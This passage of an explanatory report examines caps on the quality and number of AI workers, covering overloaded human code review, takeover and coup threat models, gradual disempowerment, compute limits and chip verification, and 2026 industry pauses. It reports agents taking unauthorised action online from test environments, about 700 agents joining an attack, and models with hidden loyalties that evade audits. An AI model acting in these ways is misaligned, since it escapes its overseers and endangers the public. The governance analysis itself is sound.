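One company has already faced a mild version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their individual output of completed code changes within a year. They met the target in the tenth month. By then the firm as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

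| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people were commenting on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Much of the old human review may have achieved little, or the damage may take longer than ten months to appear, and the data fit either explanation.

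Open-source software shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

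Giving reviewers AI tools has not clearly solved this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study in which nearly all the developers had used AI for reviewing, found no evidence that it removes the difficulty of handling a large volume of code. The study can't establish cause and effect, since overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

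All of this happened when output roughly tripled. It is hard to be confident that human review would work with 10,000 AI workers per supervisor.

### What human quality adds

Every method of oversight described so far ends with a person judging whether a piece of work is right. Someone has to read the sample, judge the cases that the monitors pass on, and know the correct answer when testing how much the monitors miss. A tax inspector could do all of this with the files of a capped AI accountant. If the accountant were far cleverer than any inspector, the inspector might read a whole file and still not know whether the scheme in it was legal.

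This is a real advantage of a quality cap, and it holds at any scale for work that somebody reads. But people may stop reading most of the work before they stop being able to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic found that the longest stretches its coding agent worked without stopping nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across new model releases, so better models may not be the only reason.

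People can also understand each part of a system while nobody understands the whole. Each payment in a money-laundering scheme may look ordinary, and ten thousand agents can each write a clear piece of a program whose overall behaviour surprises everyone. No one person understands the whole of a large bank either, but for nearly every part of it, investigators can question somebody who understands that part, whereas with AI workers there may be nobody like that to question.

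Comprehension audits are meant to keep such a person in place. A team passes only if at least one member can explain each important aspect of the work. If it fails, it must fix the problem before any release that depends on the work can go ahead. No laboratory has tried the scheme. It would also need people who can still understand the work, and Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at reading and debugging code.

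Strict oversight of this kind would slow change, with or without a quality cap. If a person had to check everything, then on the earlier assumption 10,000 supervisors could support only 100,000 AI workers, and the other 99.9 million would have to wait. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as the company's models write it. A company in that position can accept the slower pace or review less. The firm that He and colleagues studied mostly reviewed less, and it had only a productivity target to meet, whereas a country at war would be under far more pressure.

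### Could human-level AI workers overpower people?

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky moves beyond mistakes to ask what would happen if AI systems with human skills coordinated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Starting with hundreds of millions of copies and later reaching billions, they could match humanity in numbers and then in resources.

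Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of increasing the number of AI systems. Firms and armies would adopt them because they were useful, and the systems would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. They would be vulnerable because people could switch off or attack their data centres. Karnofsky thinks a large AI population could get round this by acquiring money, human allies and its own sites to run on. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

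In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says he believes the whole case for extreme concern holds even if AI is never smarter than a human. But he assumes that AI matches the most capable people, so a cap at the level of the median person would weaken his case considerably.

The main reply is that the AI systems might not act together. Citizens have always outnumbered their governments and are about as capable as the people in them, yet they rarely unite against them. Karnofsky himself describes a hopeful outcome in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals.

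That hope depends on how many different models there are. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Rodriguez, imagines up to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three models, and counts the result as "basically 10 minds". He is talking about superintelligence, but the count would be the same under a cap. If most of the workers are copies of one model and that model has a dangerous flaw, there is no safe majority. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined the attack and 500 did not, so the agents did not all act alike, but the safe ones were not a majority either.

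A cap would help the defenders somewhat. Capped AI workers could not invent a weapon that human experts could not imagine, and investigators with equally good AI might foresee their plans. The workers would probably have to wait until they ran much of the economy or the armed forces before trying to seize control, so people monitoring them would have time to notice.

### Coups without soldiers

AI workers who obey perfectly bring a different danger. Coups have always needed many people to go along with them. In August 1991, an attempt to seize power in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

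They describe three routes. A head of state or a general could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems they sell to the government or the army. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The paper discusses AI that is more capable than people, but only the last route requires such AI. A robot soldier only has to fight about as well as the human it replaces, and an AI official capped at human quality only has to process the arrest warrants. Even the last route might still partly work under a cap, because exclusive control of a million expert AI hackers would be a great advantage even if none were superhuman.

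The main reply is that a government can refuse to build such a workforce. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If ten suppliers each provided a tenth of an army's robots, a secret loyalty in one supplier's model would affect only a tenth of the force. Using several suppliers protects less well against a president who already commands all the robots. Stopping him would require AI that refuses illegal orders, or enough human soldiers in the right posts. Audits that sample ordinary work would also miss a secret loyalty that appears only on the day of the coup.

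A quality cap makes those audits more promising, because human experts can follow what a capped system does when they test it. Slow procurement and a shortage of capable robots would delay the danger further. But staff work doesn't require robots, so a ministry could replace its officials years before an army replaced its infantry.

### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, the institution has a little less reason to serve them. People could keep the right to vote while their votes had less and less influence. The changes would also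 reinforce one another, because wealth affects politics, which in turn shapes the rules for making money.

This argument depends on even less AI ability than the other two. AI only has to be good and cheap enough for institutions to prefer it, so a cap at expert level would do little to prevent that outcome. Good oversight of each AI worker wouldn't prevent it either, because each could be doing exactly what its employer asked.

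Sceptics reply that those who control obedient AI can use it to protect themselves. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, and everyone could have an AI adviser as good as a minister's. That may well work where governments already answer to their citizens and act early, but it is less reassuring elsewhere. Governments funded by oil revenue rather than by taxing their citizens often give those citizens little attention, and a government funded by revenue from data centres might do the same.

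How much leverage people keep depends partly on who is right about bottlenecks. In the earlier example, the tenth of tasks that only people could do accounted for 92% of all spending once AI work became a hundred times more plentiful. Workers that scarce could bargain hard or strike. If robots took over the remaining tasks, people would lose that leverage. A cap at the level of the median person would preserve some of it by leaving expert work to people, but mostly experts would have it.

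## Limiting the number of AI workers as well as their quality

A government that didn't want 10,000 AI workers for every human supervisor could limit the number of AI workers. A quality cap doesn't limit that number, and neither does most existing law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold doesn't depend on how many copies of a model are run after training.

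### What a scale cap could limit

Governments could set a limit at several points between the chip factory and the battlefield.

| What the cap limits | Growth it slows | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | AI that designs better AI | Run more copies of existing models |
| Compute for running AI | AI workers whose output pays for more AI workers, and AI researchers who make AI cheaper | Make each copy cheaper to run |
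| Copies per operator | The workforce of any one company or ministry | Divide the copies among more operators |
| Pace of deployment | Reinvestment, because idle AI workers earn nothing | Set up new operators |
| New chips and power stations | Reinvestment, and the loop through better chips | Make each copy cheaper to run |
| Particular uses, such as weapons | AI-run armed forces | Convert civilian systems |

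A limit on training compute mainly caps the quality of AI workers and does little to limit their number once a human-level model exists. Limits on chips, power and the compute used to run models directly restrict reinvestment, because an owner can't turn AI workers' earnings into more workers without more capacity to run them, except by reducing the compute or power each one needs.

Limiting how fast the AI workforce grows would give institutions time to adjust. If a law allowed each operator to add no more than 20% a year, a ministry with 10,000 AI workers would need nearly four years to reach 20,000, and would have about 62,000 after ten. Companies could evade the rule through new subsidiaries, so it would have to cover whole corporate groups. The law would also have to set how many AI workers a new firm could start with.

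A ban on autonomous weapons would address part of the military danger without restricting AI in hospitals or accounting. But a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so inspectors could not enforce the ban by counting drones.

### Aguirre's limit on running compute

Besides his rules on autonomy, Aguirre proposes two hard limits on computation. The total computation behind an AI system's output, including training, could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and a system could not run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, no developer had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model. He equates the second limit to about 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would have to start reporting at a hundredth of either limit.

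A regulator would need to know what counts as one system. Aguirre proposes tracing each output back through every computation that could have changed it, including the work of other AI systems, and stopping only where a person had made a significant change. A thousand AI engineers who built on one another's designs would therefore count as one system, while ten thousand AI accountants who never shared their work would count as separate systems, each far below the limit.

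A limit on each system suits Aguirre's purpose of preventing superintelligence, including any that might emerge from very large teams, but it does much less to restrict the total number of AI workers. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could run about 170 systems at the limit.

### How many workers a compute limit allows

If a human-level AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each system could contain

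10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 workers

The owner could instead run 1,000 workers at a hundred times human speed, so the limit restrains speed as well as number.

A fixed limit loosens as software improves. If the same work takes a third as much compute each year, then after five years the limit allows

100,000 × 3⁵ ≈ 24 million workers

To keep the number at 100,000, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which about 400 H100s could supply. A company that had bought 100,000 chips for one system would have to disconnect 99,600 of them. Aguirre wants an international agency to have the power to lower the limit. He also warns that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if AI in general improved as fast as image recognition has, where the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year.

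The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is an estimate for the human brain, not a measurement of any AI system. Carlsmith's higher estimate was ten times larger, and Karnofsky assumed a tenth as much. Judging by today's language models, the number could be lower still. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) needs about two operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment. At 50 tokens a second, it would use about 10¹³ FLOP per second, though nobody knows whether such a model could do a whole person's job.

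| FLOP per second for one worker | Workers per system at first | After five years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 million | 2.4 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 million | 240 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 24 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 2.4 million |

The same compute limit could therefore allow a workforce the size of a small town or of a large country. Once human-level systems existed, a regulator could narrow that range by measuring how much compute they used to do ordinary jobs. But developers would have a reason to submit an inefficient version for the test and make it more efficient afterwards.

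Better software would also weaken a limit on a country's total compute. If the United States stopped adding chips today, it would have enough to run about 20 million copies of a human-level system. If software efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could run 180 million copies after two years, more than the country's human workforce. To prevent that, the government would have to remove chips or restrict research on efficiency.

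### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would restrict research. It was written by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence.

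| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved techniques and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Only at declared sites, within 120 days |
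| Making AI chips | Monitored, with a possible limit on yearly output |

The training limit is far stricter than Aguirre's. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. The cluster limit corresponds to about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. At full use, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft does not limit how many copies of a model may run. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before any system can automate AI research, so they hope there will be no human-level workforce to limit. They accept that if running a model could by itself cause catastrophic harm or automate AI development, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would take more invasive measures. Governments would face much the same problem if human-level AI already existed under a quality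 cap.

In such a world, the most useful part of the draft might be the power to limit chip production. The two leading governments could restrict output to replacements for old chips and a "modest expansion" for approved uses. That would limit the number of AI workers everywhere by limiting the hardware available to run them.

The research ban would help stop better software from weakening the cap, but perhaps not enough. It covers research on more efficient chips and on methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed to develop general-purpose AI. A method that only reduced the compute needed to run an existing model might be legal, although it would add just as many workers. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. That would no longer be true once expert-level AI existed,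 because anyone who could run a copy could use it to do the research.

If the ban failed, the rules on clusters would soon become impractical. With threefold gains each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one chip within three years to provide the same protection.

### Could inspectors find the chips?

Inspectors can enforce a limit on chips without knowing what the chips are doing. They would start with a register like the one *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, in which owners record which chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. The supply chain also has few points to monitor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

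Existing chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. At 0.6 of an H100 per worker, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could run about 1,700 AI workers. Such a site might alarm people who think a single secret project could produce a superintelligence, but it would make little difference to a limit on a workforce of millions. A million hidden workers would need 600,000 H100s and about 440 megawatts of electricity, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. However, Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought more chips than that into China by the end of 2025, so hiding a workforce of that size might be possible.

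Owners could also spread a workforce over many small sites, because training a large model requires very fast links between chips but running separate copies does not. Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing the training ban by fitting data centres with slow cables, so their chips can run AI but not train it. But the same difference weakens a scale cap, because the 600,000 H100s would fit into 37,500 clusters of 16, each just small enough to escape inspection. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters for this purpose, and sellers might notice purchases worth nearly $19 billion.

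Chips could do some of the monitoring. In Aguirre's scheme, an authority licenses a certain amount of computation, and the chip stops after using that amount unless the authority renews the license. The authority could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 km away, because light travels 300 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways.

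Aguirre thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version of metering. Scher and colleagues expect owners to get around the security on current chips, and cite an estimate that chips able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors on site or existing chips switched off. Metering might therefore work on companies some years before it works on governments.

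Even perfect metering would count only operations, so it wouldn't show how many AI workers are running or what they are used for. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden work. A ban on military uses would face this difficulty, especially since armed forces would not want foreign inspectors looking at their software.

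A serious scale cap would have to include existing chips. Some plans would register only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Today's chips would make up less than 3% of the world's AI compute after three years if the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but a scale cap is supposed to stop that growth. The more successful the cap was, the longer unregistered old chips would remain a large part of the total.

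### Staying out and breaking out

A country outside the agreement could keep adding AI workers after its members had stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lead in chips would last longer than a lead in models, because copying a model is much easier than building a data centre.

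The draft tries to give countries a reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members could normally buy neither chips nor the machines to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project. Governments seem less likely to go that far because a country had 30 million AI accountants when its limit was 20 million.

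Members might also leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it looks difficult to protect such agreements against a country that later decides to break them. How quickly that country could expand its AI workforce depends on what the cap limits. If the cap limits running compute, a government could double its AI workforce in a day by switching on idle chips, but if it limits chip production, the government would first have to make more chips and perhaps build new factories. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips and the industry that makes them, which might make a breakout take a decade or more, but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.

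Governments would also have to agree on each country's share. A limit of 5 million H100-equivalents per country would let China almost triple its stock and make the United States give up more than half of its own, while a freeze would preserve America's sevenfold lead.

Naval powers faced a similar problem in the Washington Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The United States, Britain and other countries scrapped dozens of large warships, which shows that governments can agree to cut a strategic asset. But Japan, which had accepted only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, resented the ratio and left the treaty system in 1936.

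### What a scale cap would cost

The strongest objection to a cap is that it would delay things people badly want. If a scale cap halved the pace of progress that Amodei expects in biology, the last of the treatments he hopes for within five to ten years would take ten to twenty. About 60 million people die each year, and earlier treatments would have saved some of those who died during the delay.

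The losses from slower growth would also compound. An economy that grew 5% a year instead of 10% would be 37% smaller after a decade. People in poor countries would lose the most if richer countries kept most of the permitted AI workers.

Aguirre replies that new medicines would be of little use if AI brought war or social collapse, and that nearly everyone could still benefit from more powerful AI if the world waited until it was safe. But many people who are ill now would not live that long. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of about GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without larger ones. This suggests that limiting training would sacrifice little growth but limiting how much models are run would sacrifice a lot, because the growth would come from using existing models much more.

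Exemptions could reduce the loss, and the MIRI draft allows them for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, among other things. But if AI workers can do any job, chips licensed for cancer research could also run AI lawyers or weapons designers. Every drug company would want the exemption, and many other companies would present their work as medical to get it.

Permits would be valuable in any case. Suppose a country allowed 10 million AI workers and each earned its owner $50,000 a year more than it cost. The permits would be worth $500 billion a year. If the government gave them to existing AI companies, it would protect those companies from competition and hand them that $500 billion. An auction would raise the money for the public, but the richest bidders could still end up with most of the AI workers. A limit on each bidder's share would help prevent that.

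Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers their treaty would give them, such as tracking researchers and concentrating AI hardware in a few places. The treaty would also put the United States and China in charge, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. This argument is weaker if a quality cap already prevents superintelligence. But a limit on copies per operator would still make it harder for a small group to seize power with obedient AI workers of human quality.

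### What the pauses and accords of 2026 limited

AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026, mostly by limiting training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, after their agents took unauthorised action on the internet from test environments.

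In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it had also paused "inference with tool-use" by those models, which meant they could not run as agents. The pause restricted running models as well as training them, but it was an emergency measure that covered only one company's best models.

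That month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

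On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks or more and that smaller research projects are continuing. If the world's AI compute is still growing 3.3-fold a year, it grows by about 15% in six weeks.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, according to the fuller Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. If a company produced a new model every six months and used each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would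 lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by a third to a half. Such a wait would slow the use of AI to design better AI, but it might not slow research that only makes existing models cheaper.

Amodei came closest to proposing a cap on scale in the last of five principles for federal legislation. UA.News reports that he considered a legal limit on the compute companies use to increase AI's abilities. He preferred to bar companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without suitable safeguards. Neither option would limit how many copies of an approved model a company could run.

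On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal for a quality cap set above the human level. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman expects the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Perplexity also stays the same however many copies of a model a company runs.

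Companies may not be free to agree on stricter limits. UA.News notes that courts could treat a joint slowdown between competitors as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Laws would solve that problem, but companies that support them may be suspected of self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and privately, whereas the argument over AI is public.

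The White House accord with six large technology companies does not appear to limit how many AI workers a company may run either. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the government announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The announced measures are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so they might catch an AI worker that misbehaves, but they do not cap the number of workers.

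A pause in training can even increase the number of AI workers. Training a leading model occupies a huge number of chips for months, and a company that postpones it can use those chips to run more copies of the models it already has.
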